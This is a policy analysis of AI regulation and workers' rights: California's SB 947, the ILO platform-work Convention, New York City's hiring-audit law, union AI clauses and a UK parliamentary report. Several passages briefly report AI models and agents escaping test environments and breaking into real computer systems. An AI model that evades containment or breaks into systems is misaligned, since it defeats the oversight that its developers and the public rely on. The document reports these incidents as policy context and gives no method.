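The International Labour Organization took a similar approach for the rest of the world. On 12 June 2026, its annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, which sets standards for platform workers on pay, safety, social security and algorithmic management, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (EPLO, 2026). Workers' and employers' delegates voted alongside governments, making the Convention a rare example of binding rules on software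 at work that workers helped to decide.

The ILO's platform work Convention protects anyone who works through a digital labour platform, whatever their employment status, according to EZA's *114th ILO Conference adopts Convention on platform work* (2026). Data labellers who pick up tasks on an online platform could therefore benefit. Labellers employed by an outsourcing company such as Sama probably would not, because they work for an ordinary employer. Neither group would be protected unless its government ratified the Convention.

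### California's veto and the law that followed

California's legislature passed separate bills on AI safety and on AI in the workplace. Governor Newsom signed the safety bill, SB 53, but two weeks later, on 13 October 2025, he vetoed the workplace bill, SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. It would also have required them to give employees and job applicants written notice that they used AI in employment decisions, according to the National Law Review.

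Newsom accepted that unregulated systems could harm workers but objected to the bill's breadth. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he criticized "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed the bill's limits on using customer ratings, which he considered useful for rewarding good staff. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes a third reason, that forthcoming privacy regulations "partially covered" some of the uses.

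The point about ratings was specific, and legislators could easily address it. The objection to notices was weaker, because a worker cannot report misuse of a system she does not know about.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, returned in 2026 with a narrower bill, SB 947, sponsored by the state's union federation. Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect in July 2027, eighteen months after SB 53 did. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone based solely on a system's output. If an employer relies mainly on the output, a person must corroborate the decision using either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use an output that this person cannot corroborate or finds misleading.

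The employee must receive written notice with the decision and can ask for a description of the data the system used about her. In a case over the decision, once someone shows the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely mainly on the system or that it followed the rules. This solves part of the evidence problem that defeats many discrimination claims.

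Workers gave up a good deal to get the law through:

| Subject | SB 7 or the June 2026 draft of SB 947 | Final SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | SB 7 required notice that an employer used AI | No notice |
| Independent contractors | The June draft covered them | Employees only |
| Predicting behaviour | The June draft banned employment decisions based on predictions of a worker's behaviour | No general ban |
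| Access to data | The June draft gave workers a copy of up to 12 months of data | A description of the data |

The committee's analysis describes a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index", which flags groups or locations where staff are likely to organise. The June draft, as the committee summarised it, barred systems that predict or punish workers' use of their legal rights. But the final law bars employers from using a system to "predict and take adverse action", so an employer might argue that it can keep the index if it punishes nobody.

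Enforcement may also be weak. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring cases, but the statute does not expressly give employees a right to sue. The penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a retailer dismisses 200 people a year based on its software's output, and checking each case would take three hours of a manager's time at $40 an hour. Skipping the checks would save $24,000, and the penalties would total $100,000 if the state caught every case. If the state caught fewer than 24% of them, the retailer would save money by breaking the law, unless damages and legal fees raised the cost.

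Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills, including SB 947, and that he signed seven. One of the new laws bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and another bans using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotions, according to Merchant (2026) in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*. The two bills Newsom vetoed would have protected health care workers.

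California's experience partly supports Assembly member Alex Bores's preference for separate bills, because the state did pass a separate law on AI at work. But that law came after the frontier law, covered fewer people and needed unusual political pressure. Union leaders had said the bills would affect their support if Governor Newsom ran for president, an incentive few other governors have.

### The British committee's findings

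Britain has no frontier AI law, so it relies on general law. From July 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, examined whether that law protects human rights. It took over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with researchers, campaigners, regulators, technology companies and the minister for AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concluded that the law is "patchy and confused".

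The committee heard about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and about prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. Many existing laws might apply, but no single body coordinates their enforcement. People often do not know that AI affected them, and the cause of the harm is hard to establish, so some get no redress.

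The committee also found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers. Suppose a small care home buys a rostering tool built on a frontier model, and the contract makes the home responsible for how it uses the results. If the tool gives disabled carers fewer shifts, they can make a claim against the home. The home may be unable to inspect the model and too small to negotiate a better contract. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, who in this case may be the developer.

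Its 20 recommendations centre on a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator that could take systems off the market. The Bill would give effect to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which Britain has signed but not ratified. The main proposals would work as follows, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*:

- The law would place heavier duties on riskier systems and models, and leave the details to codes of practice that are quicker to update.
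- Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone supplied or used them.
- Everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence on high-risk systems, according to their role.
- Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI with significant effects on people, and explain what they use it for.
- Parliament would ban subliminal techniques, emotional inference, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, after a public consultation on the exact list.

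The bans would extend to very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to "evade effective human control". The committee names artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples. It justifies banning them by the severity of the threat to human rights, so its report shows that a rights approach can address catastrophic risk. The proposal would go further than any frontier law in Europe or the United States.

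The ban would be hard to apply without a more precise test. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in 2026, yet few people would call them superintelligent. Legislators would have to decide whether that incident showed a capacity to evade control, and whether better containment would make such a model legal.

The government promised legislation on "the most powerful artificial intelligence models" in the King's Speech of July 2024 but has not introduced a bill. Even that bill would have done little for most people affected by AI today, because the government described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to evidence published by UK Parliament. *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that the two-month deadline for answering the committee passed in November "with no commitments". Privacy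 International, which gave evidence, has joined others in writing to the Prime Minister and the minister for AI.

### A warehouse worker's claim

A hypothetical dismissal shows where existing law fails. Suppose a woman has worked for 14 months at a warehouse in Leeds. Her target is 800 items in an eight-hour shift, and she picks 100 an hour when the equipment works. Her conveyor is broken for 40 minutes a day, so she picks about 733 items, or 92% of the target. The software counts the stoppage as idle time and recommends dismissing anyone below 95%. In December 2026, a manager looks at her score for two minutes and signs her dismissal letter.

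Her strongest argument would be that the dismissal was unfair, because a reasonable employer would have checked the conveyor. But employees in Britain normally need two years' service to make that claim. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts this to six months from 1 January 2027, so a colleague with the same record who was dismissed a month later could take the case to a tribunal and would have a good chance of winning.

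She could next turn to data protection law, which would require the employer to give her a copy of her data. That might reveal the mistake. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, British employers can fully automate most decisions if they inform the person, let her contest the decision and offer human intervention. Her employer would reply that the manager made the decision. She would have to persuade the data protection regulator or a court that a manager looking at a score for two minutes was not meaningful human involvement. Even if she succeeded, the law would not automatically give her the job back.

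Discrimination claims require no minimum period of service. If she were pregnant and the software had counted her extra breaks as idle time, she would have a strong claim. But anyone could lose their job because of a broken conveyor, and being treated badly because of faulty software is not in itself discrimination.

A claim against the software vendor or the developer of its model would probably fail as well. She has no contract with either, and English law seldom lets people recover purely financial losses from a company in that position.

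In Germany, she would probably have won under ordinary employment law. Employees in all but the smallest workplaces gain protection against unfair dismissal after six months. If there is a works council, the employer must also consult it before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. The council could have objected to the monitoring software before it produced a score. The AI Act, whose main workplace duties have not started, would help her much less.

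### Eight ways to fill the gaps

The eight options in Adams-Prassl's brief would apply to employers in general, not just platforms. Several would extend a rule that already exists for a smaller group.

| Option | Closest existing rule in Europe |
|---|---|
| Ban monitoring in private spaces and off duty, and monitoring meant to manipulate staff or predict union activity | The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work |
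| Allow algorithmic management only on limited legal grounds, and only if it is proportionate | The GDPR, which accepts wider grounds, including an employer's "legitimate interests" |
| Tell applicants and staff which systems the employer uses, and how | The AI Act's notices, from December 2027 |
| Give worker representatives the same information, and individuals' data if they consent | The Platform Work Directive, for platforms |
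| Ban automated dismissal in all circumstances | The Platform Work Directive's requirement of a human decision |
| Create a right to accurate employment decisions | The GDPR's requirement of accurate personal data |
| Strengthen representatives' rights to information and consultation | EU consultation law, which covers major changes in larger workplaces |
| Require yearly impact assessments of algorithmic management | The AI Act's rights assessments, mainly by public bodies |

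The ban on automated dismissal is the most striking protection, but it would not have helped the woman in Leeds, because a manager signed her dismissal letter. A right to an accurate decision would have been more useful, because she could have shown that the score measured the conveyor's failures and not her work, however long the manager had spent on the decision. The same right could help applicants who lose a job offer because a background check confuses them with someone else, an error the brief reports as frequent.

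The options are also limited because they place duties on employers, who can disclose only what their suppliers tell them. An employer cannot explain how much weight its software gives each factor if the vendor does not know how the underlying model uses those factors.

### Missing law and weak enforcement

For long-serving employees in Europe, most of the gap in protection is weak enforcement. The law already forbids unfair dismissal and discrimination, but people lack evidence, money or a regulator with time for their case. The British committee listed resources and technical expertise among the limits on what regulators can do. New procedures can also slow a case down. Under the Omnibus, only the AI Office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. If a national authority asks the Office to act on such a system, the Office has up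 to four months to say whether it will.

Job applicants have a right to equal treatment, but until December 2027 the AI Act does not require European employers to tell them that a high-risk system is assessing them, and California dropped that requirement from SB 947. A better-funded regulator would help with the cases that reach it, but it would take new law to ensure the other applicants are told they may have a case.

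Independent contractors outside the platform rules, British employees with short service and most American workers have no right to a fair dismissal for a regulator to enforce. California has filled part of this gap for employees there, and Britain will narrow its own in January 2027 by shortening the qualifying period for all employees.

Existing law is weakest on what frontier developers owe the people their models harm. General law rarely requires a developer to test for bias, help an employer answer a complaint or correct a fault that hundreds of products share. It is therefore reasonable to argue that other laws cover an employer's own decisions, at least in countries with strong employment law, but not faults and information that only the developer controls.

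## Do rights assessments and worker participation change outcomes?

Legislators could make frontier developers test for bias, or give workers a say over AI, but these duties are useful only if companies then behave differently. The clearest evidence would be cases where a developer corrected a hiring tool after an assessment, or an employer dropped a monitoring system because staff objected. A few such cases exist, but there is much more evidence on whether companies complete the paperwork, and most of it concerns employers that use AI, not the developers of frontier models.

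### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

In July 2023, New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results by sex and race, and tell applicants about the tool. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. But the law sets no limit on how biased the results can be and does not let applicants sue.

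For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The search and a follow-up survey found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets one of these conditions, and two companies could use the same software while only one of them needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students also did not submit applications, so they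 would have missed any notices that employers sent by email. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, and compliance may differ elsewhere.

One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools for jobs elsewhere but not in New York, because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had also avoided the tools, although the city had not yet taken action against anyone. So the law changed some employers' decisions, but applicants gained from this only if the recruiters who replaced the software were less biased, which nobody measured.

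### What the published audits left out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all the audits the researchers could find up to November 2024, 116 in total. The audits' main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal impact, though this threshold is not the legal test for discrimination.

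Just over half of the audits (53%) reported at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios concerned race, or race and sex combined. The better results are doubtful because 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants.

Suppose another 50 people of unknown sex applied in the example above. If they were all women and the software rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it selected all 50 women, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. On the worst assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure would be 28%.

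Some audits had little connection to the employers that published them. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes none of its own applicants. At least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores.

The audits also don't show whether any vendor made its software fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups seemed to reuse the earlier data, and without a version number, a reader cannot tell whether the tool had changed.

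Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, and Local Law 144 does not require the employer to correct the tool. In a companion study, auditors reported that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

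### Why the city found so few breaches

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law but received few. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had been given no new resources for the job (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The New York State Comptroller found a simpler explanation for the lack of complaints: 75% of the calls auditors made to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

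The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because most test complaints did not reach it. It agreed to handle complaints better and review audits more carefully, but declined to study why complaints were rare or to set up a process for finding breaches without them.

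New York tested a weak kind of rights assessment, in which employers decide whether they are covered and don't have to fix the faults they find. The results are a good reason not to copy that design, but they are much weaker evidence against a law that makes companies report their findings to a regulator and fix serious faults.

### Privacy and human rights assessments

European organisations have had to assess high-risk uses of personal data since the GDPR took effect in 2018, and other countries used privacy assessments long before that. But researchers have rarely measured the effects of these assessments, so there is little evidence either way on whether they work. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of privacy assessments in practice. Only four were quantitative, and many of the interview studies had weak methods.

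For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025. Organisations often improvised their assessments instead of following an established method, and interviewees felt the process neglected the people whose data was at stake. The researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts, so the sample may not be typical. They also collected opinions about the process, not records of what organisations changed as a result.

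Some of these professionals discussed building the AI Act's fundamental rights assessments on their existing data protection work. This would save time and might reduce the "assessment fatigue" that worried some of them. But employers could then neglect affected people in the new assessments too.

At least one technology company has limited a product in ways that match concerns raised in its own human rights assessment. Google consulted the firm BSR while developing software that recognises celebrities in video, then offered the software only to approved media companies and let celebrities opt out. But Google was already wary of selling facial recognition, so it might have imposed similar limits anyway. Outsiders also have to rely on accounts from Google and BSR, which Google paid.

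### Worker representatives on company boards

Companies that choose to consult their staff may already be better managed than those that don't, so researchers who compare the two groups can mistake the benefits of good management for the benefits of consultation. They can avoid much of this selection problem by studying cases where a change in the law, rather than the company's own choice, determines who gets representation.

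A 1994 German reform created this kind of natural experiment. Stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, which appoint and monitor top managers. The reform kept this requirement for older companies but removed it for those incorporated after 10 August 1994, unless they grew beyond 500 employees. Two similar companies founded a few months apart could therefore have different boards for years. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared wages at companies founded shortly before and after the cutoff. As a check, it also looked at limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

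They found no effect on wages. In a later summary of this research, Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, put the largest wage gain consistent with the data at about 4%, whereas American studies typically find that union members earn 10% to 20% more. Companies with worker representatives did not invest less either, although some economists had predicted that they would. Studies elsewhere have found similarly modest effects:

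| Reform | Comparison | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1991 | Companies above and below the 150-employee threshold for a new right to representation | Small wage gains and higher labour productivity | Companies and staff negotiated the form of representation, which was often weaker than in Germany |
| Ten reforms in Europe, 1960 to 2019 | Countries that adopted a reform and similar countries that did not | No significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or labour's share of income | Wide margins of error |
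| France, 2015 | Large companies that had to add worker representatives | Similar to Germany and Finland | Covers large companies only |

Jäger and Schoefer suggest that the effects are small partly because worker representatives are nearly always in a minority, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European employers also consult their staff informally, so a formal seat adds less.

This research weakens the argument that worker representation drives away investment, but it also gives little reason to expect much from a few board seats. It mainly measured wages and company performance, so it cannot show whether representatives stopped intrusive monitoring or delayed a plan to replace staff with AI. The German result also cannot be used to predict what would happen under Isabelle Ferreras's plan for a workers' veto.

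### Works councils, surveys and collective bargaining

German works councils, which can block monitoring software, deal more directly with AI at work than boards do. About 40% of German workers have a works council. The 1994 reform changed boards, not works councils, so it provides no estimate of the councils' effects.

Selection bias is a serious problem when comparing workplaces with and without a council, because staff decide whether to elect one. If they do so mainly when managers treat them badly, councils could appear harmful even where they help. Councils could also appear to help when they have no effect, if they are more common at large, profitable companies.

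Surveys on AI have the same weakness. Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 companies in finance and manufacturing across seven countries for the OECD. *The Impact of AI on the Workplace* found that consultation and training were associated with better outcomes for workers. The survey took place in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and relied largely on workers' and managers' reports about their own workplaces.

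Selection could make consultation look more effective than it is. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of workers are happy with AI at companies that consult them, compared with 40% at other companies. If the companies that consult also choose less intrusive software, perhaps 55% of their workers would have been happy without any consultation. Consultation would then account for only five points of the 20-point difference, and the survey could not show this.

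Research on collective bargaining calls for similar caution. Jäger and Schoefer report that, in a study of 18 advanced economies they conducted with Suresh Naidu, countries where collective agreements cover more workers have much less wage inequality. But the direct effect of an agreement on individual workers' pay is too small to explain the whole difference. Agreements may also influence pay at companies they do not cover, or these countries may differ in other ways. An American state that adopted sectoral bargaining should therefore not expect its wage inequality to fall by the full difference seen between countries.

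### The Hollywood writers' agreements

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, won limits on AI after a strike that began in May 2023. The main rule, which concerns pay and credit, is that AI-generated text does not count as literary material. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay must therefore treat her as its first writer and cannot pay her only the rewrite fee.

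Under the 2023 agreement, a studio may not require writers to use software such as ChatGPT, and it must tell them if any material it gives them contains AI-generated text, according to the WGA. Writers can use AI themselves if the studio agrees. The agreement did not stop studios from training AI systems on scripts they own, as Fortune (2023) pointed out.

The guild can find breaches mainly through the studios' disclosures, reports from members, and meetings with the companies at least twice a year. A writer who is not told that a draft is AI-generated may have no way to tell, especially if a producer has edited it first.

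Before the 2026 negotiations, the guild's magazine, Written By, reported that the guild had met with every major studio and seen no evidence that any were using AI to write scripts. The pay rule may have worked, since it removes much of the saving from starting with an AI draft. But the studios might have found AI drafts too poor to use, or used AI without disclosing it. A better test would compare these writers with similar writers whose contracts had no AI clauses.

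The guild's members approved a new agreement in April 2026 with 90% of the vote, according to the WGA (2026). It runs until May 2030 and keeps the earlier AI terms. A studio must now notify the guild if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The agreement does not guarantee a payment or give the guild a veto.

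The AI clauses do not stop studios from making fewer programmes, so a writer can keep full credit for any script she writes and still be out of work for most of the year. In its summary of the 2026 agreement, the WGA blamed an industry contraction for reducing the number of writing jobs and straining its health fund.

### Two AI tools at Politico

Journalists at Politico used a clause they had bargained for in their 2024 contract to get two AI products withdrawn. The contract required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would substantially affect their jobs. It also required AI used in newsgathering to meet the newsroom's ethical standards and have human oversight.

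Politico introduced two AI products without giving notice. One published live summaries of political events, including the 2024 Democratic convention, and the other wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. An arbitrator ruled in November 2025 that Politico had breached the contract in both cases, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He found factual errors in the summaries and "glaring errors" in the reports, which no editor had reviewed.

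After months of further negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to bring back the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Unlike New York's audits, this process led directly to a product being withdrawn, but it took the union nearly two years from its first formal complaint in August 2024.

The journalists had several advantages. They could spot mistakes by reading the tools' output, they could easily prove that the company had not given 60 days' notice, and the arbitrator's ruling was binding. A warehouse worker usually cannot see how software calculates her score, so her union would need access to the data before it could make a similar case.

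One victory also cannot show how often such clauses work. The account comes from the union that won, and unions are less likely to publicise the cases they lose.

### Who shaped the EU's Code of Practice

People can also take part in writing the rules for frontier developers. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) put civil society's share at 11% and industry's at nearly half.

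Developers had better access to the drafting, as well as more allies taking part in it. The AI Act, as quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, lets the AI Office invite developers to "participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society organisations "may support the process". The European Commission invited developers to separate workshops with the drafters' chairs. Nemitz and Oueslati complained that a few leading American companies received privileged access again as the drafting neared its end.

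Meta used a confidential lobbying paper to attack the second draft of the Code as "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The third draft then made discrimination an optional risk. This sequence is consistent with industry influence but does not prove it, because the drafters gave a legal reason for the change. Developers did not get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the final Code.

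Rights groups regained some of what they had lost when the final Code made developers at least consider risks to fundamental rights. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights and copyright, while developers had "obtained important concessions". The human rights organisation WITNESS also welcomed the final text in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, but criticised the closed-door talks with industry.

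It is hard to say how much the rights groups' participation contributed, because the Act's negotiators had also protested and the Commission had more reason to listen to them than to a campaign group. Technical experts could get recommendations adopted without a public fight. A policy committee of the computing society ACM made recommendations at the Commission's invitation, and several were included in the Code, according to ACM's *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The drafters may already have agreed with some of them.

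All these groups obtained changes to a text. Whether applicants benefit depends on how developers and the AI Office apply it.

### Does the evidence apply to frontier developers?

Apart from the evidence on how the Code was drafted, this evidence is mostly about deployers and ordinary employers. The research on audits applies better to developers than the research on worker representation does.

New York City placed its duties on employers partly because it could not regulate software companies based elsewhere. Employers and their auditors often could not examine the model or its training data, an obstacle a frontier developer would not face. A regulator could also publish every developer's report in one place, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend for future audit laws.

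A developer would have more trouble getting realistic data. It seldom knows which applicants an employer rejected, let alone their race or sex, so it would have to rely on artificial tests. New York's random scores show why a regulator would need to specify those tests, for example by requiring comparisons of paired CVs. The makers of hiring software would still have to test their finished products, because their own instructions to the model can introduce bias.

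New York's experience also suggests that developers will often decide that discrimination falls outside their duties under the EU Code. But they must still describe their process to the AI Office, whereas a New York employer that decides it is exempt does not have to file anything.

The research on company boards is a poor guide to AI laboratories, because we can't tell from average wages whether staff would vote to delay a dangerous model. The Politico case is more relevant, because laboratory staff could negotiate a similar right to notice before a release, enforced by an arbitrator. But Politico's journalists were protecting their own work, and laboratory staff would have less reason to use their bargaining power to protect people outside the company.

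## Does attention to catastrophic risk crowd out workers and rights?

A government can guard against AI catastrophes and protect job applicants at the same time, but unions and rights groups have argued since 2023 that, in practice, work on catastrophes displaces work on jobs and rights. If they are right, a narrow frontier law could harm workers even if each of its clauses is sensible.

### The Bletchley letter

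On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations and experts wrote to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Their main complaint was that the summit had "marginalised" the "communities and workers most affected by AI" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). The TUC, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, coordinated the letter. Union federations from Britain, Europe and the United States signed it, as did Amnesty International and Mozilla.

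The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote "existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival), and objected that the companies that built the systems were helping to shape the rules. They wanted attention for people already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision or facing unfair loan profiling based on their postcode. They also demanded "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm, both at the summit and afterwards. They did not specify which decisions those communities would help make or who would choose their representatives.

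They argued that tackling present harms would help in managing later ones, and did not ask Sunak to ignore future dangers. Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) more bluntly urged Britain not to be led by "speculative discourses" on existential threats. "Speculative" was a fair description of loss of control in 2023, but is much less fair now that AI agents have escaped test environments and broken into real computer systems.

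The organisers had explained their choices before the letter appeared. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, said the small venue limited attendance to 100, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. Sunak said people need not lose sleep over existential risk, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised. He wanted a first international statement on the nature of the risks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, argued that international discussions had not examined frontier AI on its own in depth.

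The small venue limited how many people could attend, but it doesn't explain why so few of them represented workers. Donelan's reason was better, because the EU was already negotiating rules on discrimination and no government forum specialised in frontier models. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh replied that well-funded organisations with links to technology companies were already working on catastrophic risks, so governments should have focused on people with less power.

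Officials knew that jobs were at stake. Progressive Britain's *Missed opportunity in AI Summit* quoted a pre-summit government paper that included a scenario in which a public backlash by 2030 started with people whose work AI had disrupted.

The letter makes three complaints about talk of catastrophe: that it distracts the public from present harms, uses up legislators' time and money, and hands the subject to technical experts and companies.

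### Public attention

The best test of the claim about public attention is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, and how likely and serious those harms would be.

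The table shows how ratings by people who read the existential risk headlines differed from the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely, so they corrected for this before judging whether a difference was statistically significant.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
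| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | −0.42, just short of significance | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk without consistently making them less worried about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was a 0.42-point drop in how serious participants thought immediate harms were, and it did not recur when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 people. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

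This is good evidence that reading a few headlines does not distract people, but weaker evidence about months of news coverage, which could affect what editors print as well as what readers think. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to examine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

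In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. They also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the Bletchley summit and rose only in August 2025, after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers work for advocacy and communications groups and recommend campaigning on everyday harms to build support for rules on AI risk in general. Such campaigns could bring jobs more attention, but they could also use workers' fears to win support for a law that does nothing for workers.

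*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of existential risk caused the surge in AI hype and investment, as critics claim. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted investment, and faster development then made people worry about existential risk.

### Legislators' time and money

The record does not show that places that passed frontier laws did little about work or rights, which we would expect if those laws used up legislators' willingness to regulate AI.

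| Place | Frontier rules | AI rules on work or rights |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, signed in September 2025 | SB 7, vetoed in October 2025; SB 947 and six other union-backed bills, signed in 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | New York City's bias audits, from July 2023 |
| Illinois | SB 315, signed in July 2026 | A ban on employers' discriminatory use of AI, from January 2026 |
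| European Union | Rules for general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | Platform Work Directive, due in national law by December 2026; most high-risk AI duties, from December 2027 |
| Britain | None | No AI law specific to work |

Every place in the table with frontier rules also has some AI rules on work or rights, and in Illinois and New York the workplace rules came first. This pattern does not show that frontier laws help workers, because legislators interested in AI may pass several laws about it anyway. It also cannot show whether California would have protected employees sooner without SB 53.

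The EU has delayed employers' main duties while its rules for frontier developers already apply. This looks like better evidence of crowding out, but the EU attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Colorado also postponed the AI discrimination law that it passed in 2024, when no American state had a frontier law. Laws on hiring software can evidently be delayed even without a frontier law competing for attention.

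Britain has passed neither kind of law. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that a deregulatory government was to blame. The government had asked regulators to support economic growth and promised to cut the cost of regulation to business by 25%. It had also narrowed the AI Safety Institute's work from safety to security and dropped algorithmic bias from its stated agenda. Security did displace a rights issue there, but the government's wish to deregulate explains far more of Britain's inaction than fear of extinction does.

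Crowding out is easier to see within a single text, such as the EU's Code of Practice, whose drafters removed discrimination from the list of risks that developers must assess. A separate workplace law would not have restored developers' duty to test for bias.

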